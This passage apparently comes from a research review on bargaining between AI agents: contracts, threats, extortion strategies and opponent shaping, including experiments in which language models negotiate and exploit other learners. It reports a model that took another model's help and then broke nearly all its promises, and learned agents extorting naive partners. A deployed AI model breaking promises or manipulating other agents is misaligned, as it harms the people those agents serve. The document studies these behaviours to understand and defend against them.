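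But the gains can be unequal even when each player pays for the same number of tiles. In the example above, Red scores 70 both without a contract and when each player pays for one tile, so Blue gets the entire surplus. Red had been told to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit, and the same models asked for one-way payments when they negotiated over points. A general preference for fairness does not easily explain both results.

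Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to find better terms. Red gains from a tile contract only if it changes its route, because Blue's chips are useless on a path of red tiles. To get a good deal, Red has to plan the new route and the contract together, whereas with points it only has to name a higher number.

In the example, both players have the same start and goal, so Red could have proposed to take Blue's route, which has four blue tiles and one red one. Blue would pay for Red's four blue tiles, and Red would pay for Blue's red tile. Red would score 85 and Blue 55, the same as with the largest payment allowed under a point contract. The prompts listed a best route for each player, so Red did not have to search for this one. Tile contracts therefore allowed terms as favourable to Red as point contracts did, at least on boards like this.

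For most of the models, the more likely explanation is that they failed to find better terms. The Llama models are harder to interpret. They made far more trades that brought them no benefit, which Wyse and colleagues attribute to an excessive willingness to help, but poor calculation would lead to the same trades. An experiment could help separate these explanations by showing the models the final scores each proposed contract would produce. If Red then demanded more tiles, its earlier restraint was probably a mistake. A model that plans better might also take more of the surplus, and the tile contracts would then be less balanced.

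In theory, the proposer has to know the acceptor's fallback value to demand the most the acceptor will concede. Wyse and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by hiding each player's position, chips and route from the other during the negotiation. On asymmetric boards, the net points promised to Red fell from 12.9 to 5.1. Red's advantage in tiles also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance.

Making the first offer also seems to help. Even on boards where the two players were in equivalent positions, Red, who made the first offer, secured about 60% of the points they promised each other. This share is well below 100%, as expected when the other player can make counteroffers. With tile contracts, the shares were close to equal.

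Most of these results come from a model playing against a copy of itself, so they show the advantage of a position and not whether a more capable model can exploit a weaker one. The 320 games between different models used only boards where each player needed the other. With programmatic tile contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged 54.0 and the smaller Qwen-3-30B averaged 47.2 when GPT-4.1 moved first. When Qwen moved first, it averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. GPT-4.1 did far worse without a contract. When Qwen moved first in those games, it used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal, then kept only 6 of its 102 promises, and scored 51.5 to GPT-4.1's 3.2. In these pairings the weaker model exploited the stronger one by breaking its promises, and the enforced contract protected GPT-4.1 from most of the loss.

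Five of the six models also played each board only once with each type of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times with each type, 1,600 games in all, and the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. But the share of games in which both of its copies finished changed by 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts, compared with about 3 or less for contracts written as programs. Small differences between contract types for the other models could be due to chance.

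## Threats and commitments that worsen another agent's alternatives

An ideal proposer's reward is W − Σdⱼ, so it gains a point for every point by which it lowers an acceptor's fallback value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine, the acceptor expects −2 if it refuses, and the proposer can charge it a signing fee of 1. If the proposer credibly threatens to do 3 points of extra damage after a refusal, the acceptor expects −5 from refusing, and the proposer can raise the fee to 4.

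| Acceptor's fallback value | Highest fee it will pay | Proposer's reward | Acceptor's reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −5 | 4 | 3 | −5 | −2 |

When the acceptor gives in to the threat, 3 points move from the acceptor to the proposer. Welfare stays the same because the proposer never does the damage. If the acceptor refuses and the proposer carries out the threat, welfare falls.

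### What makes a threat credible

As in the river example, a proposer that would lose by carrying out its threat has to bind itself to carry it out. If causing the damage reduced the proposer's reward by 1 point, the proposer would get −3 instead of −2 after a refusal. Without a commitment, the acceptor would not believe the threat, and the acceptor's fallback value would stay at −2.

The threat works only if the acceptor learns of the commitment before it decides and the proposer cannot undo the commitment. The commitment must also rule out the damage if the acceptor pays, because otherwise paying might not protect the acceptor. In repeated games, a player can also make threats through how it responds to its partner's past moves.

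In the contracting procedure of Christoffersen and colleagues, a contract binds nobody until every acceptor agrees, so the proposer cannot use it to worsen what another agent gets by refusing. Under other procedures, an agent can bind itself without anyone else's agreement.

### Promises that the promiser never pays

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies a procedure with no acceptance stage. All players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay each other if certain actions occur, then play the game with the promised payments added. Everyone knows the rewards, and making and enforcing promises costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie proved that even under these conditions, players sometimes do not pay each other to choose the best joint plan, and that promises can destroy a good outcome the players would have reached without them.

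*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Player 1 promises to pay 20 points to player 2 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. The table lists player 1's reward first.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Original rewards | Rewards after the promise |
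|---|---|---|---|
| swerves | swerves | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| swerves | goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| goes straight | swerves | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| goes straight | goes straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Before the promise, player 1 would rather swerve than crash, so the players can settle on (1, 2), which has the highest total. After the promise, player 1 does better by going straight, getting 2 instead of 0 if player 2 swerves and −10 instead of −19 if player 2 goes straight. Player 2 sees this and swerves. Player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets 0, and welfare falls from 3 to 2.

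Player 1 never pays the promised amount, so the promise is less generous than it looks. It works as a penalty player 1 imposes on itself for swerving, and any amount above 11 would have the same effect. The outcome (2, 0) was already an equilibrium of the original game, so the promise causes harm by removing the better equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises, assuming the resulting equilibrium is the worst one for that player. In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives the introduction of promises only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. This is because a player can cancel its partner's promises by promising the same amounts back, then add whatever promises suit it best.

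In Chicken, both players have a solo payoff of 2, since player 2 can use the same trick. No outcome gives both players 2, because the highest total payoff is 3. Neither original equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium with promises the players would have to choose their promises at random.

Jackson and Wilkie's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players choose whether to contribute. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. But the first player can do better by instead promising the second slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including the first player's own. The first player then prefers not to contribute, while the second still does. The first player's reward rises from 2 to almost 3, the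 second's falls from 2 to just above 0, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.

Whether unilateral payments can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the size of the rewards. In the version used in the earlier sections, a player could pay its partner 1 to cooperate and then defect, but this would leave the player with 0 − 1 = −1, the same as mutual cooperation. Cooperation is possible in this version by Jackson and Wilkie's full criterion, which also accounts for the promises that sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues' summary that unilateral payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore true of only some versions of the game.

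With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game survives when players can promise each other payments. A player can commit not to take an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it does. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising to return the money. With three players, a player who wanted to cancel it would have to repay both payments but would receive only one. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third whose only role is to hold a bond. But bad equilibria survive along with good ones, so the theorem does not imply that larger groups will do well.

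### Why a right of veto helps

Geffner and colleagues consider a second stage in which each player votes on the promises, and a single vote against cancels them all. In Chicken, player 2 would get 0 under player 1's promise. If player 2 expects (1, 2) in the original game, it votes to cancel, and player 1 gains nothing by promising. The veto does not help player 2 if it expects (2, 0) in the original game, because it gets 0 either way.

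The veto has to cover the commitment itself, not just the payment, because player 1 could promise to burn 20 points instead of paying them to player 2. Player 1 would have the same reason to go straight, and player 2 would have no payment to refuse. Geffner and colleagues consider such a broad veto "typically unrealistic", since it assumes that players can nullify other people's binding contracts. They propose making promises in small stages instead. A training environment can easily impose a veto because it enforces every contract, but on a public blockchain anyone can deploy a program without asking the people it affects.

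Consent can also allow agreements that unilateral promises cannot. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 4 each, mutual defection yields 3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. To persuade its partner to cooperate, a player would have to pay more than 3. Even if it then defected, it would keep less than 2, which is worse than the 3 from mutual defection, so neither player gains from a one-sided offer. But a player can offer to pay 3 for cooperation on condition that the other makes the same offer in return. If the other refuses, both offers lapse.

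The order of commitments also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that some efficient outcomes are easier to sustain when two players make their offers in turn rather than simultaneously. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a seller who knows whether a product is sound and a customer who must decide whether to trust the seller's advice. The seller can promise a refund, and the customer can promise a tip.

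No order of commitment between the seller and the customer guarantees a good result. If both commit at the same time, welfare can be lower than in any equilibrium of the game without promises. If the seller commits first, welfare is always at least as high as the customer's best fixed choice, such as always buying, would produce, but the best outcome may be unattainable. If the customer commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, but there may also be very bad ones.

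### Two agents that can both propose

Even when agents can veto contracts, an agent can still improve its position before the bargaining starts. In a constructed example, A and B can produce 10 together, and each would get 2 alone. B will make the only offer, so A expects 2 and B expects 8. Before B's turn, A can spend 1 on equipment that raises what it would get alone to 5 but is useless once they cooperate. If A buys the equipment, B has to offer A 5. After paying for the equipment, A ends up with 4, a gain of 2, and B ends up with 5, a loss of 3. Total welfare falls from 10 to 9.

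Christoffersen and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent improves its position through an earlier contract instead of a purchase. Their efficiency theorem still holds if the same agent proposes repeatedly, but the outcome is inefficient in their example with two proposers. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and agent 1 may propose only as long as it cooperates while agent 2 defects. After that, agent 2 proposes. To remain the proposer, agent 1 offers a contract that keeps play at this outcome, so welfare is −3 in each round instead of −2.

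This example is only a sketch and seems to have a gap. Under the stated condition for agent 2 to accept, agent 1 gains from the contract only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, but the paper's experiments use 0.99. Even below 0.5, agent 1 appears to have a better option. If γ is 0.4, the contract gives agent 1 at most −1.8 per round, a discounted total of −3. It could instead propose mutual cooperation for one round and charge agent 2 a fee of 1. It would then get 0 in that round and −2 in each later round, when agent 2 proposes, for a discounted total of about −1.3.

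An agent that can charge for the efficient plan has no reason to propose a wasteful one, so the problem seems to arise only when the earlier contract is limited in some way. In the equipment example, the limit is that the agents cannot negotiate before A buys the equipment. If they could, B would pay A between 2 and 3 not to buy it. Such limits are common in practice, and the contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' own experiments had no signing fee. Letting agents take turns proposing contracts might divide the gains more fairly, but if the contracts are limited, it could also reduce the total gains.

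### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Smart contracts let an agent bind itself without anyone's consent. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this as an extra move at the start of a game, in which the agent publicly and irrevocably deletes some of its later options. Everyone then plays the game that remains. Because the agent can delete different options in different branches, its later actions can depend on what the others do.

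*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which agent 2 has a coin that it can keep or give to agent 1, and agent 1 can then set off a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, agent 2 keeps the coin because the threat of war is empty, and agents 1 and 2 get payoffs of 0 and 1. If agent 1 can first deploy a program that starts the war unless it receives the coin, agent 2 gives up the coin, and the payoffs become 1 and 0.

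Agent 2 could protect itself with a program that never gives up the coin. This defence is reliable only if agent 2 deploys its program first, because agent 1 then gains nothing by threatening it. If agent 1 goes first, it can deploy a program that starts the war if agent 2's program would keep the coin. Landis and Schwartzbach compare this to the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders how to respond to a nuclear attack. If an enemy has already ordered its forces to strike if the letter calls for retaliation, a letter meant to deter an attack would cause one.

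In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the others respond. It is named after an economist who modelled dominant firms this way in 1934. Landis and Schwartzbach define a Stackelberg attack as a self-executing commitment that changes a game's equilibrium so that the attacker gets more or others get less. A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium rewards stay the same when agents can make such commitments, in any order. For instance, a game is resilient if all agents have the same favourite outcome and already reach it.

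Two games with the same purpose can differ in this respect. Landis and Schwartzbach analysed two programs that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In the first, the buyer also puts down a deposit, which it loses if it disputes the delivery of a genuine item. Suppose the buyer values the item at 10, the price is 6 and the deposit is 2. The buyer gains 4 from an honest sale. But the seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to disputing a genuine delivery. The buyer would then gain 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it complies and loses its deposit.

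The seller earns nothing extra from this attack, so the result depends on the assumption that a seller with nothing at stake prefers the buyer to do worse. The second program resists the attack because it sends disputes to an outside arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forces a false dispute might lose the case, so the buyer has less reason to comply.

More agents create more opportunities for attack. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a three-agent game whose outcome two commitments can change but one cannot. The first agent threatens to choose a branch where the third agent's choice would hurt the second, unless the second commits to the first agent's favourite outcome. The third agent can defuse the threat by committing to a different choice before the others commit, but not if it commits last, because the others know it will then choose whatever is best for itself. Landis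 and Schwartzbach prove more generally that a game that resists attack when several agents can commit also resists it when fewer can. Checking whether a game resists attack is quick for two agents with full information but computationally intractable in general.

Some attacks benefit nearly all the participants at the expense of one. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), one bidder commits to a tiny bid if all the others bid even less, and to its normal bid otherwise. For example, an auctioneer might sell two identical items to three bidders who value one at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the two highest bidders each pay about 6. If the highest bidder makes the commitment and the others respond with smaller bids, it gets an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second. The leader's gain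 rises from 4 to about 10. The expected gain rises from 0 to about 3 for the bidder with the lowest value, and from 2 to about 4 for the middle bidder. The auctioneer loses almost all of its revenue of 12. Expected total welfare falls from 18 to 17 because the second item may go to the bidder who values it least.

All the results in this section so far are theorems or worked examples about rational players, not observations of trained agents. A learning agent might never discover that it can gain by promising 20 points in an outcome it dislikes, and a partner that did not understand the promise might drive straight and crash.

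### Giving threats a harmless target

Researchers have run experiments on a defence against threats called a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that a person gives an AI agent so that others can threaten something harmless instead of something the person cares about. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat the advertising threat. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success.

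Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the market would cost Bob 50, the advertisements would cost him 200, and his agent gives in to 40% of threats. Bob's expected loss from Alice's original threat is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = 140. If she threatens to burn money instead, his expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20. The surrogate goal prevents the damage from threats that fail, but it does not reduce what Bob loses when his agent gives in.

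To find out whether language models can behave this way, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. For each scenario they sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. A method succeeds if the model gives in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

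- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, so that it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the scenario contains a money-burning threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model does not know in the last step that the real threat is harmless.
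- The three-step procedure is the same, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, followed by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices least, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when the model could not reason before answering. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on them, mostly because it refused more questions.

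The prompts partly produced the behaviour that these methods preserved. In early trials, some models tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore added instructions to vary the models' responses and stop them from giving in to pointless threats. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 and the other models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. A newer model might follow the simple prompt better, or it might refuse more threats whatever the method.

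It is less clear whether surrogate goals would work against a real extortionist. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about her burning money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer this harmless threat to an ordinary one, since both are equally effective. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice does not know about the surrogate goal, or ignores it, the agent could refuse more of her threats and Bob could suffer more damage.

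It may also be unclear what the harmless version of a threat is. An ordinary threat might draw in a third party that burning money would not affect, or Bob might be able to answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, which has no equivalent when Alice burns money. The goal could also create new threats, because someone who cannot harm Bob can still burn money. The experiments do not show how often these problems would arise, since the threats came from written scenarios and no other agent chose which threat to make.

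## Exploiting the way another agent learns

Threats and promises work on a rational partner because the partner can reason about them, but many learning agents do not reason this way. A naive learner adapts to past rewards without modelling how others exploit that adaptation. Another agent can steer the learner by committing to a policy under which the behaviour that earns the learner the most reward earns the committed agent even more.

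### Extortion strategies

The best-known case comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied with positive payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Press and Dyson showed that one player can enforce the following relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does:

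own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P)

Here P is the payoff of mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. In the literature on repeated games, an extortion strategy is any strategy that enforces this relation. Such a strategy needs only the outcome of the previous round. The table gives an example for χ = 3.

| Previous round (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's payoff minus 1 | Partner's payoff minus 1 | First amount minus 3 × second | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
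|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperated, cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such strategies work. The fourth column measures how far a round departs from the relation, and the extortioner uses that number to adjust its chance of cooperating in the next round. If it has just cooperated, the chance changes from 1 to 1 plus 1/26 of the number, and if it has just defected, from 0 to 1/26 of the number. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, these changes average zero over many rounds. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, which is the relation with χ = 3.

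Against a partner that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 out of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the partner averages 7 × 3/11, or about 1.91. If the partner always defects, both average 1. Under this relation, the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round, although the extortioner defects in more than a third of them.

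An extortioner that is too greedy leaves its partner almost no reason to cooperate. With χ = 5, the extortioner gets at most 3.94 and the partner at most 1.59. As χ grows, the extortioner's maximum approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1.

Press and Dyson also simulated partners that repeatedly made small changes to their strategies to increase their own payoffs. Every simulated partner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. A partner that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can instead defect, which reduces both players' payoffs, until the extortioner lowers χ. But this fails if the extortioner has fixed its strategy.

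People can give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen little point in punishing a program that would never change its strategy.

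Adapting slowly can be an advantage. Hilbe and colleagues simulated the evolution of hosts and their symbionts as they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. When both populations evolved at the same pace, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus in one simulation. If the hosts had evolved quickly, they would tend to start defecting all the time against the symbionts they had led to cooperate, and would lose that cooperation.

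Whether an extortion strategy is also extortion in the broader sense of gaining by a threat depends on what the players would otherwise have done. If both would have defected, the partner gains 0.91, and the result resembles a one-sided contract. If both would have cooperated, the partner loses 1.09 because of the threat of further defection.

### Agents that learn to shape other learners

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by algebra. Researchers have since trained agents to influence how other agents learn, an approach called opponent shaping. An early method, LOLA, adjusted an agent's policy to account for its partner's next learning step, but it needed access to the partner's internal parameters and looked only a few steps ahead.

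*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the short horizon with a method called M-FOS, which treats each complete repeated game as one move in a larger game. M-FOS chooses a policy for the next repeated game, the agents play that game, and the partner then updates its policy by its usual learning rule. Training rewards M-FOS for its total over 100 such moves, so it can accept an early loss if this makes the partner easier to exploit later.

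The experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards from the earlier sections, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each. Against M-FOS, a naive learner averaged −2.14 and M-FOS averaged −0.51. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2.

No fixed extortion strategy can push a partner that responds optimally below that level. M-FOS pushed a naive learner below it by changing its policy faster than the learner could adapt. It first played tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, until the learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a partner that computed a near-optimal response to each new policy, M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy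 and averaged −0.71.

In these small games, M-FOS could read its partner's policy directly, but in the Coin Game it saw only the partner's past behaviour. In that game, two agents move around a small grid and gain 1 point for each coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Two standard learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played a standard learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62.

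Learners usually play many games in parallel and update their policies on the average result, so no single action much affects what they learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by crediting each action with its small effect on all the parallel games that follow the learner's update. The agent does not need the partner's parameters or learning rule, but it has to infer from a long memory of past games what kind of partner it is facing.

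In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent got naive learners to cooperate early in a series of games and exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS update rule in the same setting defected from the start and earned less. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. The naive learners did more of the river cleaning than their exploiters and used the freeze less often. Their share of the total reward was poor, but they still earned more than naive learners paired with agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples.

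Language models can also learn to shape each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of gemma-2-2b, a small model, in repeated games. The naive copy saw only the previous round and updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had learned from five episodes, so it could learn how its play changed the partner's later behaviour.

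| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have secured a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. By then the partner may have been trying defection too rarely to learn that it gave a higher payoff. The shaper did about as well against partners that began by cooperating roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage.

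These results show that a language model can exploit another model while that model's parameters are still changing. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, which chose each action with a single token and could not reason in text or negotiate. A deployed model with fixed parameters might still adapt within a conversation, but they did not test that kind of learning.

### When two shaping agents meet

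Two players with fixed extortion strategies hold each other to the payoff of mutual defection. Each demands a surplus over that payoff χ times as large as the other's, and because χ > 1, both demands can be met only when both surpluses are zero. Agents that continue to learn can avoid this outcome. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, almost the same as full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat.

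Meulemans and colleagues explain how extortion can turn into cooperation. An extortion strategy rewards its partner for cooperating more. If the partner is another extortioner that can learn, it responds by cooperating more, and the two gradually become cooperative.

This depended on whom the agents trained with. In groups that contained both naive learners and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other. In groups without naive learners, every agent ended up defecting. Learning to extort naive partners gave the agents a reason to stop always defecting, and without such partners they never discovered that their actions could change how others behaved. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in a similar way, at first only against naive learners and then increasingly against copies of itself.

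Other shaping agents do badly against each other. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated if each anticipated only a few of its partner's learning steps. If they looked further ahead, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, where a crash costs each driver 100, LOLA learned to go straight to make its partner swerve. It averaged 0.94 per game against a naive learner but −85.96 against another LOLA agent.

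Shaping can also help a partner. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, two naive learners settled for hares in 90% of training runs and averaged 1.30 each. A shaper led its partner to hunt the stag in every run, and both averaged 3.96. Cooperation between learners can hurt others, however, as when sellers learn to keep prices high together.

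### Contracts that stop paying

An agent that offers contracts can also exploit a learner without threatening it. In a standard economic model, a principal (the proposer) pays an agent to work. Under a linear contract, the principal pays the agent a fixed share of whatever it produces. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies what happens when the agent is a learner and the principal can change this share every round.

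A mean-based learner judges each action by the total payoff it would have earned if played in every past round. If one action's total is clearly behind another's, the learner almost never plays it. More precisely, in a game of T rounds, if an action trails another by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs.

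Against such a learner, the principal can use what Guruganesh and colleagues call a free-fall contract, which pays well for a while and then pays nothing. The learner keeps working because work still looks profitable on average.

In this constructed example, the learner can idle at no cost and produce nothing, do moderate work that costs it 1 and produces 2, or do hard work that costs it 1.75 and produces 3. Moderate work is worthwhile if the principal pays at least half of the output. Hard work costs 0.75 more than moderate work and produces 1 more, so it is worthwhile if the principal pays at least 75%. If the principal must offer the same share in every round, it does best by offering 50%, which earns it 1 per round, compared with 0.75 if it offers 75%.

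Suppose instead that the principal pays 75% for the first 200 of 300 rounds and nothing afterwards. It adds a tiny bonus, ignored here, so the learner prefers hard work while the pay lasts. The table shows the totals the learner bases its choice on, and what each side has actually earned.

| After round | Total for idling | Total for moderate work | Total for hard work | Learner's earnings | Principal's earnings |
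|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 250 | 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 250 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | −75 | 0 | 350 |

Once the pay stops, hard work loses 1.75 per round and moderate work loses 1, so the learner switches to moderate work. It continues for 100 unpaid rounds because the total payoff for moderate work stays above zero until the last of them. The principal earns 350, or about 1.17 per round, compared with 1 under the best fixed contract. The learner averages 0. If it had stopped working when the pay stopped, it would have kept 100, or 1/3 per round.

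The principal pays exactly what it offers in each round, so it never breaches a contract. The learner correctly tracks what each action has earned on average but does not respond to the change in pay, which is a different mistake from a language model misjudging a single offer.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the principal can use only linear contracts, no sequence of offers does better in the long run than the best free-fall contract. The principal can fix the whole schedule in advance, without observing the learner. With more complex contracts, other schedules can do slightly better. In one example found by computer search, the principal earned at most 0.753 per round with the best free-fall contract and at least 0.764 with another schedule.

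A principal trained by reinforcement learning would not necessarily discover this. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained a principal to reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes commitments it would later want to abandon. In their Coin Game experiment, the principal aimed to maximise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. It got them to stop taking each other's coins by paying just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues point out that learning to profit from a commitment is harder, because the principal must watch the agent learn over long periods and receives little reward along the way.

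The free-fall results are theorems about a class of algorithms, so they do not show how long a neural network would keep working without pay. Many reinforcement learners update mainly on recent experience, so they would probably stop sooner than a learner that weights every past round equally.

### Why low swap regret protects a learner

The learner in the example has done nothing wrong by the most common standard in learning theory. External regret is the difference between what a learner could have earned by playing the single best action in every round and what it did earn:

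external regret = maxᵦ Σₜ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action the learner played in round t, uₜ gives an action's payoff in that round, and b is the alternative action. After 300 rounds, always idling or always doing moderate work would have earned 0, and always working hard would have lost 75. The learner earned 0, so its external regret is zero. A learner is called no-regret if its external regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

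Swap regret is a stricter standard. It considers each action separately and asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing that action with another in just the rounds when it played it:

swap regret = Σₐ maxᵦ Σₜ:ₐₜ₌ₐ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(a)]

In the example, the learner would gain nothing by replacing hard work with another action in the first 200 rounds, but would save 100 by replacing moderate work with idling in the last 100 rounds. Its swap regret is therefore 100, or 1/3 per round, which is what it lost by continuing to work after the pay stopped.

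*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that low swap regret removes the principal's advantage. For linear contracts, the argument has three steps:

1. Group the rounds by the action the learner played, and calculate the average share the principal offered in each group.
2. If swap regret is close to zero, the learner could not have gained much by replacing its action throughout a group. The action must therefore be nearly the best response to that group's average share.
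3. The principal's average earnings from the group are about what it would get by always offering that share. No group can earn it noticeably more than the best fixed contract, so neither can all of them together.

In other games, the same result limits the other player's average payoff to its Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to a fixed strategy when the learner responds optimally. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse. If an algorithm does not guarantee low swap regret, there is a game in which some opponent can exceed its Stackelberg value by a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That game may give the opponent many actions, so the learner may not be exploitable in every game it is likely to play.

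The same weakness appears outside contracts. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a two-player game in which one player repeats an action for the first half and then switches to another. A mean-based learner keeps responding to the whole history, so the player who switches earns more than their Stackelberg value. This would not work against a learner with low swap regret, because it tracks payoffs separately for the rounds in which it took each action.

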